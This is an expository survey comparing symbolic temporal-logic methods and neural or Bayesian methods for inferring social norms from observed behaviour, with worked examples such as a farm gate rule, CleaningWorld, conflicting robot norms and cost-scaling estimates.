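# Symbolic and neural methods for learning norms from behaviour: expressiveness and scalability

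## What learning a norm from behaviour involves

A norm is a rule, shared by a group or imposed on an agent, that obliges or forbids something, possibly under a condition or before a deadline. Norm inference is working out a norm from observed behaviour. Researchers also call it norm identification, norm learning, norm recognition or norm detection. The task arises when a machine has to operate among people or other machines whose rules nobody has written down for it.

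Symbolic methods search a formal language for an explicit rule that explains the recorded behaviour, while neural methods train a network to score how acceptable actions are. An explicit rule is readable and can refer to past events, but finding it can take a great deal of computation. A network can handle large and continuous settings, but the standard kind scores each moment separately and does not produce a readable rule. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in expressiveness, the range of norms that a rule language or network can represent, and in scalability, a term with several meanings.

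### A norm and its parts

For example, a footpath across a farm might have one rule: whoever opens the gate must close it before leaving. Three yes-or-no facts, called propositions, are enough to record a visit: *open* (the walker has just opened the gate), *close* (the walker has just closed it) and *leave* (the walker is leaving the farm). Here are two visits of five steps each.

| Step | Walker A | True for A | Walker B | True for B |
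|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaches the gate | none | approaches the gate | none |
| 2 | opens it | *open* | opens it | *open* |
| 3 | walks through | none | walks through | none |
| 4 | closes it | *close* | looks at a map | none |
| 5 | leaves | *leave* | leaves | *leave* |

Walker A complies with the norm and walker B does not, yet step 5 looks the same in both records. Checking whether the gate is open at that step would not show whether a walker complied either, because a walker who found it open and left it open has not broken the norm.

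Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, write such a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, and a deadline. The gate norm becomes (*open*, O(*close*), *leave*), where O marks an obligation. A trace violates an obligation if the condition holds at some step *i*, the deadline holds at a step *j* no earlier than *i*, and the obliged fact holds at no step from *i* to *j*. A trace violates a prohibition if the condition holds at *i*, the forbidden fact holds at *i* or later, and the deadline does not fall between the two. The gate norm can also be written as the prohibition (*open*, P(*leave*), *close*), which forbids leaving after opening the gate until it is shut. The same visits violate both versions as long as no two of the three facts hold at the same step. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining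 Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, make the general point that the distinction between obligations and prohibitions is one of convenience.

*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) calls an obligation "in force" between its condition and its deadline. A recording may stop in that interval, with the gate open and the walker still on the farm. Under the definition above, no violation has occurred yet. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) instead treats the last state of every trace as a deadline, so this walker counts as a violator.

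Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, also attach a sanction to each norm, and contrast sanctioning with regimentation, which makes violation impossible. A spring that shuts the gate would regiment the gate norm. An observer would then see every walker leave the gate closed, but could not tell whether the walkers were following a rule or a mechanism was closing the gate.

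### Preferences, habits and instructions

A walker who turns back to close a gate may be following a norm or may just like closed gates. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate the two explanations formally. Each agent has its own reward function, which represents its desires, while a norm is a function that takes an agent's whole history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. The learner assumes that everyone complies with the same norms nearly all the time. Behaviour that an agent's own interests fail to explain is evidence of a norm. For example, if twenty walkers with different destinations all lose half a minute closing the gate, a shared norm explains this better than twenty individual tastes.

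*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead defines norms by how people react to behaviour. Behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A large group of people must maintain this pattern, though they need not know one another. Under this definition, a universal habit is not a norm if nobody would react to someone dropping it, and a norm can exist even if few people follow it. The choice of definition affects whether a learner should look for regular compliance or for other people's disapproval, and many of the data sets in this field contain only one of the two.

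Imitating a community differs from learning its norms, because an imitator also copies habits that no norm requires. Suppose the norm is to close a gate, and local walkers also whistle as they close it. A newcomer who copies everything will close the gate and whistle. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with language models. A newcomer model joined a community that debated exam questions and refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke a hidden norm, such as a rule to replace "because" with an invented word. When the community also had habits that it did not enforce, the newcomer copied them along with the norm, and continued to do so when copying them was penalised.

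The results of a second experiment were milder. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in a grid world where a newcomer must infer an arbitrary norm from other agents' behaviour and from public sanctions. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never named the habit as the norm. The conditions were easier, though, because the model had already mastered the eight norms and a red cross marked every violator, whereas violators in the debating community received only an unhelpful reply.

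Stating the norm in words removes most of the difficulty. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a single violation in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to infer the norm, and in 90.7% when it was told the norm. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% by inference. Some inference is still needed when a norm is stated. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) distinguishes "normative testimony", which is what a person says, from the norm the person believes in. Someone who says "do not share my medical records" may not mind her mother seeing a prescription, and may never have thought to mention the exception.

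### From trajectories to traces

Most of the methods model the setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of one agent's states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on up to a final state. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) adds to the MDP a set of propositions and a labelling function L, which maps each state to the propositions true in it. Applying L to every state of a trajectory gives a trace, the kind of record shown for walkers A and B.

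This step deliberately discards information, such as the walker's speed, the weather and the exact position of every sheep, so that a rule-learner has far less to search through. But the choice of propositions also limits which norms it can find. If the designer left out *close*, no search over traces will recover the gate norm.

A reward, constraint or policy (a rule for choosing actions) is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action. An MDP's transitions are Markovian by definition, but the norms of the people acting in it may not be.

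### The gate norm in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Four of them matter here, and the sign ¬ means "not":

- X *close* (next): the walker closes the gate at the next step.
- G ¬*open* (always): now and at every later step, the walker does not open the gate.
- F *close* (eventually): the walker closes the gate now or at some later step.
- ¬*leave* U *close* (until): the walker does not leave until closing the gate, and does close it.

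The gate norm is G(*open* → (¬*leave* U *close*)), where the arrow means "if … then". In LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, X fails at the last step because there is no next one, and the second part of an until-formula must come true before the trace ends (Neider and Roy, 2025, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*). The formula therefore rejects the unfinished visit with the gate still open, matching the convention that the last state is a deadline. Replacing U with the weaker operator W removes the requirement that the gate ever be closed and gives the lenient reading.

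Formula size is the number of symbols in the formula's syntax tree, the diagram that shows how its parts nest. The gate norm has seven: G, →, *open*, U, ¬, *leave* and *close*. Neider and Roy instead count distinct subformulas. The gate norm also has seven of these, but their example, (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), where ∨ means "or", has eight symbols and only six distinct subformulas, because G q occurs twice.

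An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step. For the gate norm it needs two states. It starts in "nothing owed", moves to "closing owed" on *open* and returns on *close*. In general, its next state is a fixed function of its current state and the current set of propositions, written qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, ℓₜ) in the notation of *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026). On walker A's trace, it moves to "closing owed" at step 2 and back at step 4. On walker B's, it is still in "closing owed" when the trace ends. If leaving always ends the trace, the final state shows whether the norm was violated. For a recording of several visits, the automaton needs a third state, which it enters at a violation and never leaves.

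The automaton also offers a way to plan with such a rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the product MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the original MDP with a state of the automaton. "Leaving while closing is owed" is then a fact about the present state, so the rule about history becomes Markovian. The product MDP can have as many states as the number of states in the original MDP times the number in the automaton.

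### Two forms of the learning problem

In one form of the problem, the learner receives traces already sorted into good and bad, and looks for a rule that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. The labels need not come from anyone who knows the norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues (2021) give the example of traffic recordings sorted by whether a collision occurred. A driver cannot directly obey "do not collide", but the data may support a norm against high speed that separates the two groups. They also prove that finding such a norm is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

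A separating norm may not exist in the chosen language. The same paper gives a good trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) and a bad trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) that no conditional norm with a deadline can tell apart. LTL can separate them with a formula requiring the second state to be s₂. In an expressive language, a consistent formula always exists, because it can list the first difference between each good trace and each bad one. Such a formula gives little information about any new trace, so Neider and Roy define the task as finding a smallest consistent formula.

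The smallest formula consistent with the traces can be the wrong rule. With only walkers A and B, it is F *close* ("close the gate at some point"), which has two symbols. A good trace from someone who passed the gate without touching it rules this formula out. To separate the gate norm from the shorter G(*open* → F *close*), the learner needs a trace from a walker who left first and closed the gate later.

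Real records contain errors too. One remedy is to accept a formula that misclassifies no more than a set fraction of the traces. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* that this allows for wrong labels but not faulty recordings. They consider every trace that can be obtained by changing up to a set number of propositions in the observed one, and require the formula to fit at least one of them. In the gate example, the traces of walkers A and B differ in one proposition at one step, so a single missed sensor reading would make a compliant visit look like a violation.

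In the other form of the problem, the learner sees demonstrations with no violations marked. The difficulty is that the formula "true" fits any set of demonstrations and is as small as a formula can be. Kasenberg and Scheutz address this by comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour. They look for a short formula that the demonstrators satisfy and that an agent acting at random would often break, and they measure the breach by a "violation cost". Neider and Roy describe another approach, which sets a maximum size and looks for a formula that fits all the demonstrations, such that no strictly stronger formula within that size also fits them. This approach correctly prefers the gate norm to G(*open* → F *close*), but it would also make whistling a rule if *whistle* were among the propositions and every walker whistled.

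### Learned rewards and learned constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also starts from demonstrations but returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. The algorithm looks for rewards that make sense of the observed behaviour, typically, according to Kasenberg and Scheutz, by separating it as far as possible from random behaviour. In the farm example, it might give a high value to closing the gate. Kasenberg and Scheutz repeat two criticisms of IRL from earlier work on machine ethics: people find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals depend on time in ways too complex for a reward function to express. The second criticism applies to rewards over the ordinary states of an MDP, but a reward over the states of a product MDP can depend on whether the walker still has to close the gate. A further problem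 for norm inference is that a single reward function combines the walker's wish to reach the village with the duty to close the gate, when the aim may be to learn only the duty.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) takes the reward as known and infers the constraints that the agent obeys while pursuing it. Li and colleagues describe the input as demonstrations from experts who respect the constraints. If the reward is for reaching the village early, the best route goes straight on from the gate. Walkers who turn back give up some of that reward, so the learner looks for a constraint that would explain why they do so. A common test is to let an agent act under the learned constraint and report its violation rate, which is the share of episodes in which it breaks the true norm at least once.

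### Newcomers in artificial societies

The problem comes from research on multi-agent systems, where software agents enter and leave a shared environment and a newcomer may not know its rules. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) describes two lines of work. In one, the newcomer watches for sanctions and learns which situations lead to them. This method suits prohibitions better than obligations, because a forbidden act appears in the record, whereas walker B was sanctioned for an omission. The newcomer also has few sanctions to learn from when nearly everyone complies.

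*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) assumes instead that the observed agents comply with the norms. A newcomer knows the plan library, the set of plans that everyone in the society uses. It observes a run of actions and identifies the goal and the plan behind it. Every task carried out and every state visited becomes a possible obligation and is removed from the possible prohibitions. The newcomer then generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point. Anything that occurs in those plans but not in the observed run becomes a possible prohibition, since one reason to avoid it is that a norm forbids it. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could connect through London but never do, "no transit through London" becomes a possible prohibition. As it observes more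 runs, the newcomer discards possible obligations that some agent did not fulfil and possible prohibitions that some agent ignored.

The method needs no sanctions or labels, but it depends on strong assumptions. All agents must share one plan library that the newcomer also knows, and the basic version assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm, so a single walker B would permanently delete the gate obligation. Oren and Meneguzzi's extension counts the runs for and against each candidate norm and keeps those whose ratio passes a threshold, but Cranefield and colleagues object that it needs prohibitive amounts of memory. The method also produces false positives. An action that every available plan contains looks obligatory, and if two forbidden places block the only way to a third, the third looks forbidden too. The paper reports no detailed evaluation, only an unpublished trial on a simulated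 road network, in which an earlier implementation identified the prohibited and obliged states and tasks when all the drivers complied.

Cranefield and colleagues combined the two approaches, using Bayes' rule to weigh sanctions and chosen plans together. Learning from compliance alone is still hard for much newer systems. In one NormGym episode, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. The model observed 173 moves that contradicted this without any penalty, but revised the hypothesis only after it was sanctioned itself.

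### What "scale" can mean

Seven quantities can grow in a norm inference problem, and a method that copes with one may fail on another.

| Quantity | In the gate example | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 100 by 100 cells, gate open or shut: 20,000 states | Planning becomes slower; a continuous setting has no finite list of states |
| Length of history | Hours may pass between opening and leaving | Two automaton states still suffice, but a learner that sees only the last few steps misses the opening |
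| Number of propositions | 3, so 8 possible combinations at each step | 20 propositions give more than a million combinations |
| Size of the rule | 7 symbols | The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially |
| Number of norms | 1 | Ten two-state automata have 1,024 joint states |
| Number of agents | 1 walker at a time | A rule about queueing depends on where everyone stands |
| Amount of data | 2 traces, which F *close* already separates | More traces rule out more wrong formulas, and each one adds to the cost of checking a candidate |

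Published experiments tend to be large in some of these respects and small in others. Cranefield and colleagues worked with almost 2,000 possible norms, but each mentioned at most two places on a map. Li and colleagues put six to ten agents in each NormGym episode, but only one norm applied to them.

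## The case for norms written in temporal logic

Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University has made much of the case for writing norms in temporal logic, starting with accountability. People judge an act partly by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that a machine working among people must be able to account for its actions in these terms. A machine that has learned only a reward function has no norm to cite when someone asks why it did something.

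An explicit norm is also easier to correct. In an example from the same paper, a shopper can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to it, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. If the chance of being caught is below about 30%, stealing has the higher expected reward, so an agent that maximises reward will steal, and an IRL learner that watches it will learn to steal too. A learner that infers formulas would also go wrong, because the behaviour it observes is at fault, and Arnold and colleagues concede that the problem is not unique to IRL. But a supervisor can read an inferred rule, delete it and write "do not leave with unpaid goods" in its place. To correct a reward function, the supervisor would first have to work out which of its numbers led to the theft.

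The third advantage is reuse. Kasenberg (2017) points out in *AI Ethics* that a reward function applies only to the states of one environment, and states elsewhere may record different facts. The gate norm mentions only *open*, *close* and *leave*, so it applies on any farm where a machine can recognise those three events. It also covers situations the learner has never seen. Arnold and colleagues consider this the whole point of having norms, because nobody should have to learn that stabbing is forbidden by stabbing a person.

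A machine can also obey a norm while planning for some other objective. Arnold and colleagues use a grid of nine cells, two of which are goals, and forbid the goal that is nearer and may give more reward. The agent learns to walk to the other goal, because it maximises its reward only over the routes that the norm allows.

Finally, a formula can refer to the past. In Kasenberg's example, whether a tenant has to pay rent today depends on whether she has already paid this month. A designer could add "already paid" to the state, but a machine that is still learning the norm cannot determine in advance which facts to add, and adding the whole history would make the problem intractable. Translating a candidate formula into an automaton adds only the facts that formula requires.

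These advantages have limits. A formula is only as readable as its propositions, which someone has to supply. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, acknowledge this, but note that IRL usually relies on hand-chosen features too. They suggest that a neural network might extract propositions from raw sensor data, though the result would be somewhat less interpretable. A formula can also be too literal. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, warn that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. For example, a walker who holds the gate for the next party and goes on ahead has broken the gate norm as written, but few farmers would object.

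### Violation cost

To infer a norm, a learner needs to measure how well a candidate formula explains what it has observed. Kasenberg and Scheutz rejected a yes-or-no test because it would not distinguish a room that is dirty for one minute from one that is never clean, as both violate the norm "the room is always clean". They instead use a measure called the violation cost, which takes several steps to compute.

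The first step translates the candidate formula into an automaton. The paper evaluates formulas on infinite traces, which have no last step at which to accept or reject, so it uses a deterministic Rabin automaton. This accepts a trace if the run visits certain states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. To satisfy the gate norm, the run must keep returning to the "nothing owed" state and never enter the permanent violation state.

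The second step is to form the product MDP and search it for regions where an agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula. Any state from which no such region is reachable receives the maximum possible cost.

The third step allows skipping. At every time step the automaton can either read the new state as usual or ignore it and stay where it was. Ignoring a state has a price, which falls with time according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The violation cost of a trajectory τ under a formula φ is the lowest total price that makes the trajectory comply:

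Viol(τ) = the minimum of Σ γᵗ over the skipped steps t, such that τ without those steps satisfies φ.

For example, walker B opens the gate at step 1, counting from 0, and leaves at step 4 without closing it. Nothing relevant happens afterwards. The example uses γ = 0.99.

- Skipping step 1 removes the opening, so B never owes a closing. This costs 0.99.
- Skipping step 4 removes the departure and would cost 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. It is not enough, because the formula also requires B to close the gate at some point, and B never does.

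Skipping steps can satisfy the norm only if step 1 is among them, so the violation cost is 0.99. Under the lenient version of the norm, which uses W instead of U, skipping the departure would be enough, and the cost would be 0.961. A second visit with the same offence, in which B opens the gate at step 11, would add 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895.

The measure therefore distinguishes one offence from two, but it does not measure harm. Kasenberg and colleagues say it assumes that a long violation is worse than a short one. This assumption suits a norm like "the room is always clean", where each dirty minute adds a step to skip. It suits the gate norm less well, because removing the single step of opening the gate repairs the trace, however long the gate stood open.

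### Comparing demonstrators with random behaviour

A formula that is always true costs nothing, so Kasenberg and Scheutz subtract the cost that an agent choosing its actions at random would incur. They compute the expected cost of a policy π by repeating the following update until the values settle:

Viol(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γ Viol(s′, q), γ Viol(s′, q′)}

Here s is a state of the MDP, q is a state of the automaton, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The automaton moves to q′ if it reads s′. The first term in the braces is the cost of skipping s′, the second is the cost of reading it, and the update uses the smaller of the two.

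The paper uses two versions of the comparison. The state-based objective uses only the states the demonstrators visited. For each trajectory, it finds the lowest-cost way of skipping steps and assumes the demonstrator acted at random after the recording stopped. Assuming continued compliance would make every formula look better than the evidence warrants. The action-based objective is based on what the demonstrators were trying to do. It records the actions they chose in each state of the product MDP, builds a policy that picks at random among those actions, and computes the expected cost of that policy. In states that nobody visited, the policy picks among all available actions. With either objective, a more negative score means that the formula separates the demonstrators more sharply from random behaviour.

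The search also has to keep formulas short. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat fit and formula size as separate goals and look for Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning that no other formula found in the same run is at least as good on both goals and better on one. They use genetic programming to evolve a population of 100 formulas, stored as syntax trees, over 50 generations. The formulas change by exchanging branches and by random mutation, and selection favours the best trade-offs between fit and size. Every candidate begins with G, which makes it a rule that applies at every moment. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran this search 20 times for each objective in each of two small simulated environments.

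### SlimChance

SlimChance has one good state and one bad state. The action *try* leads to the good state with a probability of 0.01, and otherwise to the bad one. *Notry* always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's norm is G *good* ("always be in the good state"). The demonstrator can hardly ever comply, so it does best by trying at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

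The true norm was among the Pareto-efficient formulas in all 20 runs with the action-based objective, but in only 2 with the state-based objective. In the other 18, the formula was G ⊥ ("always false"), which no behaviour can satisfy. It is as short as the true norm and received almost the same state-based score. The states alone give almost no evidence that the demonstrator was trying to reach the good state, whereas the actions make this obvious.

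Even with the action-based objective, a longer formula fit better than the true norm. The true norm scored −0.46, while G(*good* ∨ X *good*), "at every step, be in the good state now or at the next step", scored a better −0.94. Each rare success also satisfies this weaker rule for the step before it, so the benefit of trying counts about twice. The true norm remained a candidate because it has only two symbols, while the longer formula has five. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not specify how to choose among the remaining formulas, which depends on how much a designer values simplicity over fit.

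### CleaningWorld

In CleaningWorld, which has 77 states and 5 actions, a robot has to clean a room on a limited battery. It can vacuum, dock, undock or wait, and the fifth action, which does nothing, is available only once the battery is dead. The norm behind the demonstrations was G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), or "at every step, keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The environment is deterministic, so the three ten-step demonstrations were identical. The robot vacuumed in four steps, spent the other six docking, waiting and undocking, and had not finished cleaning when the recording ended.

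The robot broke its own norm most of the time because it had to recharge. A learner that accepted only formulas satisfied by every demonstration would have rejected the true norm. Violation cost avoids this problem because it compares the robot's unavoidable violations with the much larger number that random behaviour would produce.

The search still never returned the true norm. The table lists the scores of four formulas and the number of runs in which each was Pareto efficient. These counts were the same for both objectives.

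| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G *roomClean* | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 |
| G(F *roomClean*) | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 |
| G((X *roomClean*) ∨ *vacuum*) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2 |
| G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), the true norm | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 |

The genetic program generated the true norm during its search, but G(F *roomClean*), "the room must always become clean again at some point", is shorter and fits better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the simpler formulas, particularly G *roomClean*, arguably describe the behaviour better than the true norm because they lead to identical trajectories.

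This defence is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the behaviour in the same room, but it weakens the claim that a learned norm can be reused elsewhere. A duty to vacuum and a duty to have a clean room produce the same behaviour only where vacuuming is the one way to get the room clean. Suppose the robot moves to a house where puddles dry up by themselves. Under G *roomClean* it could attend to another room while a puddle evaporates, but under the true norm it should go on vacuuming. The demonstrations contain no evidence about which of these the owner wants, and neither a faster search nor more recordings of the same room would supply any. The learner needs demonstrations in an environment where the candidate norms lead to different actions, and the authors propose that a future learner could construct such environments and ask the demonstrator to act in them. Later tests do not remove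 the difficulty. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* mentions several simple domains in which the method found norms that explained the observed trajectories, which is a weaker result than finding the norm that produced them.

Neither experiment tests the advantage that temporal logic is supposed to have over rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that an ordinary reward function could represent the goal in both environments by giving a high reward for the good state or a clean room, and that IRL would probably find this function faster. When Kasenberg and colleagues later compared norm inference with IRL on a norm that does require memory, they gave the formula to the demonstrator and noted that searching for it would take a long time.

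### Running time

A run in CleaningWorld took on average 19,139 seconds (about 5 hours 20 minutes) with the state-based objective and 32,932 seconds (about 9 hours 9 minutes) with the action-based one. In SlimChance, the averages were 175 and 372 seconds. Each run scores roughly 5,000 candidates (100 formulas in each of 50 generations), so the action-based objective took between six and seven seconds per candidate in CleaningWorld.

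Updating the violation cost takes most of the computation time. One iteration takes time O(|S|²|Q||U|), where |S| is the number of states in the MDP, |Q| the number of states in the automaton and |U| the number of actions. The update visits each of the |S||Q| states in the product MDP and, for each of the |U| actions, sums over |S| possible next states. There is no second factor of |Q| because the choice between reading and skipping determines the automaton's next state.

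The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of states. An environment with 10,000 states, such as a grid of 100 by 100 cells, has about 130 times as many states as CleaningWorld. If everything else stayed the same, a run would take about 16,900 times as long, so nine hours would become about 17 years.

That figure is a worst case, because it assumes every action could lead to any state. In most environments an action leads to only a few. A robot on a grid moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and in CleaningWorld each action has exactly one result. A program that stores only the possible transitions does work proportional to |S| instead of |S|², and the nine hours then grow to about 50 days.

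The published timings are closer to this milder estimate. Between SlimChance and CleaningWorld, |S|²|U| grows by a factor of about 3,700 and |S||U| by a factor of 96, while the measured times grew by factors of 109 and 89. Two environments are too few to establish a trend, and fixed costs such as translating formulas into automata probably account for much of the time in the smaller environment. But even 50 days is impractical for a single norm on a modest grid.

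Kasenberg and Scheutz call scalability the major drawback of their approach, which they consider "certainly intractable" for much larger sets of states and actions. Their search also tends to return simple formulas that fit fairly well and miss complex ones that fit better, because there are so many more long formulas than short ones. A year later, Kasenberg and colleagues wrote that the general problem of efficiently inferring logical norms from behaviour "remains open". Other researchers have since found faster ways to search for formulas.

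Even with a faster search, the learner would need to know how the environment responds to every action before it could estimate what a random agent would do, because the update uses the transition probabilities P. The method also assumes that the demonstrator observes the full state and that no other agents are present, which excludes many settings where people's norms matter.

### Conflicting norms

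People's norms often conflict. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) avoids this by extending violation cost to several norms. Each norm has its own automaton and a weight, and ignoring the norm for one step adds that weight, discounted as before, to the violation cost. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total violation cost.

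Their example is another cleaning robot, which has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people who are speaking (5), do not get damaged (200) and do not let people get injured (40,000). In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, much less than the 200 for damage, so the robot waits. In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

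The last scenario exposes a weakness in the discounting. The robot can now warn the person about the glass, but the person is probably on the telephone, and interrupting has an expected cost of 3.96. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass where it is for ever at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up. With γ = 0.999, leaving the glass for ever would cost 1,000, and clearing it up would be the better choice. The robot's moral choice therefore depends on a parameter whose purpose is to keep infinite sums finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call discounting future wrongs debatable.

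This method also scales badly as the number of norms grows. Ten two-state automata multiply the number of states by 1,024, and the number of actions grows by the same factor because the agent chooses at every step which norms to ignore. The paper reports that time and memory grow exponentially and that the method becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms.

The planner must be given both the norms and their weights. The group later inferred the weights from exemplary behaviour, but the norms themselves were already known. Another approach by Kasenberg and others replaced the weights with an order of preference and restricted the formulas to those that a finite record can show to be either violated or satisfied. Neufeld (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, notes that this version still needs a model of the environment. AIhub's *Combining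 MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a framework from outside the group that handles conflicts by treating each norm as a separate objective for a reinforcement learning agent, but it too starts from norms that someone has already written down.

### A retreat to simpler norms

The group's 2025 norm learner no longer searches over temporal formulas. Scheutz and Little write in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier methods had formal guarantees but "were only feasible in small domains". Their replacement learns which actions are obligatory or permitted in each state during a given task. If all the demonstrators take the same action in a state, that action is obligatory, and if they take different actions, each is permitted. Any action nobody has taken is forbidden until there is evidence to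 the contrary. The learner needs only one pass through the demonstrations and no automata, transition probabilities or comparison with random behaviour.

They tested it in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions, where the first task was to fetch a shopping basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions that required a decision. With so little left to learn, it completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well. On a full shopping trip, it could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training. A standard IRL algorithm took about 50 hours on the basket task alone.

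The learner is faster but can express less. An obligation to go west from a particular square depends only on the present state and task, so it cannot reflect earlier events except through the plan that divides the shopping trip into subtasks. Most of these obligations are also not norms in any ordinary sense. The demonstrators were reinforcement learners trained to reach the basket quickly, so a square where they all turned west was probably on the shortest route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. Like a newcomer who copies everything the locals do, the learner treats habits as norms, in its case as a deliberate precaution. The precaution works in a deterministic world, because a learner that only repeats what compliant agents have done cannot break a norm. If actions can have unexpected results, the learner may end up in a state that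 no demonstrator visited, where every action counts as forbidden and it cannot continue.

A second algorithm recovers some of the lost generality. It finds the places all the demonstrators passed through, checks which propositions changed between them, and turns each change into an obligation to make that change at some point. From two shopping trips it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules are readable and should apply in other supermarkets. But the simulation enforces twelve norms, including ones against stealing carts, blocking the exit and standing too close to other shoppers. Of the inferred rules, only the duty to pay resembles any of them. The other eleven norms mostly prohibit things, and an algorithm that looks for changes shared by all the demonstrators cannot detect what they all avoided.

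The group's more recent work has moved towards language models. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models can extract norms from a situation and use them to work out what a speaker is referring to. This approach relies on what a model has already learned from text and does not infer norms from recorded trajectories.

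## The case for simpler rules and Bayesian inference

Scoring one temporal formula in CleaningWorld took seconds, and the search had to score thousands. Some researchers avoid this search by fixing a list of simple candidate rules in advance. The learner gives each rule a prior probability and updates it after every observation, so it never has to start again. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the list, but the learner can find only the norms on it.

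### Updating belief in one rule

Suppose four routes lead from the farm gate to the village. Three cross a hayfield, and the fourth follows a lane around it. The candidate norm is "never cross the hayfield", and the alternative is that there is no norm. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, a walker is equally likely to take any of the four routes if there is no norm. If there is a norm, the walker complies with probability *c* and takes the lane, the only permitted route. Otherwise, the walker ignores the norm and picks from all four.

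If *c* is 0.9, the probability that a walker takes the lane is:

- without the norm, 1/4 = 0.25
- with the norm, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, here the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

Each walker who takes the lane therefore multiplies the odds by 0.925/0.25 = 3.7. The table starts from a prior probability of 5%.

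| Observation | Factor | Odds | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.053 | 5% |
| First walker takes the lane | 3.7 | 0.195 | 16% |
| Second walker takes the lane | 3.7 | 0.721 | 42% |
| Third walker takes the lane | 3.7 | 2.67 | 73% |
| Fourth walker crosses the hayfield | 0.1 | 0.267 | 21% |

Any route through the hayfield has a probability of 0.25 without the norm and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 with it, so each violation multiplies the norm's odds by 1 − *c*. If the learner assumed perfect compliance, this factor would be zero, and no later evidence could raise the odds again. This is why Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method permanently deletes a norm after a single violation.

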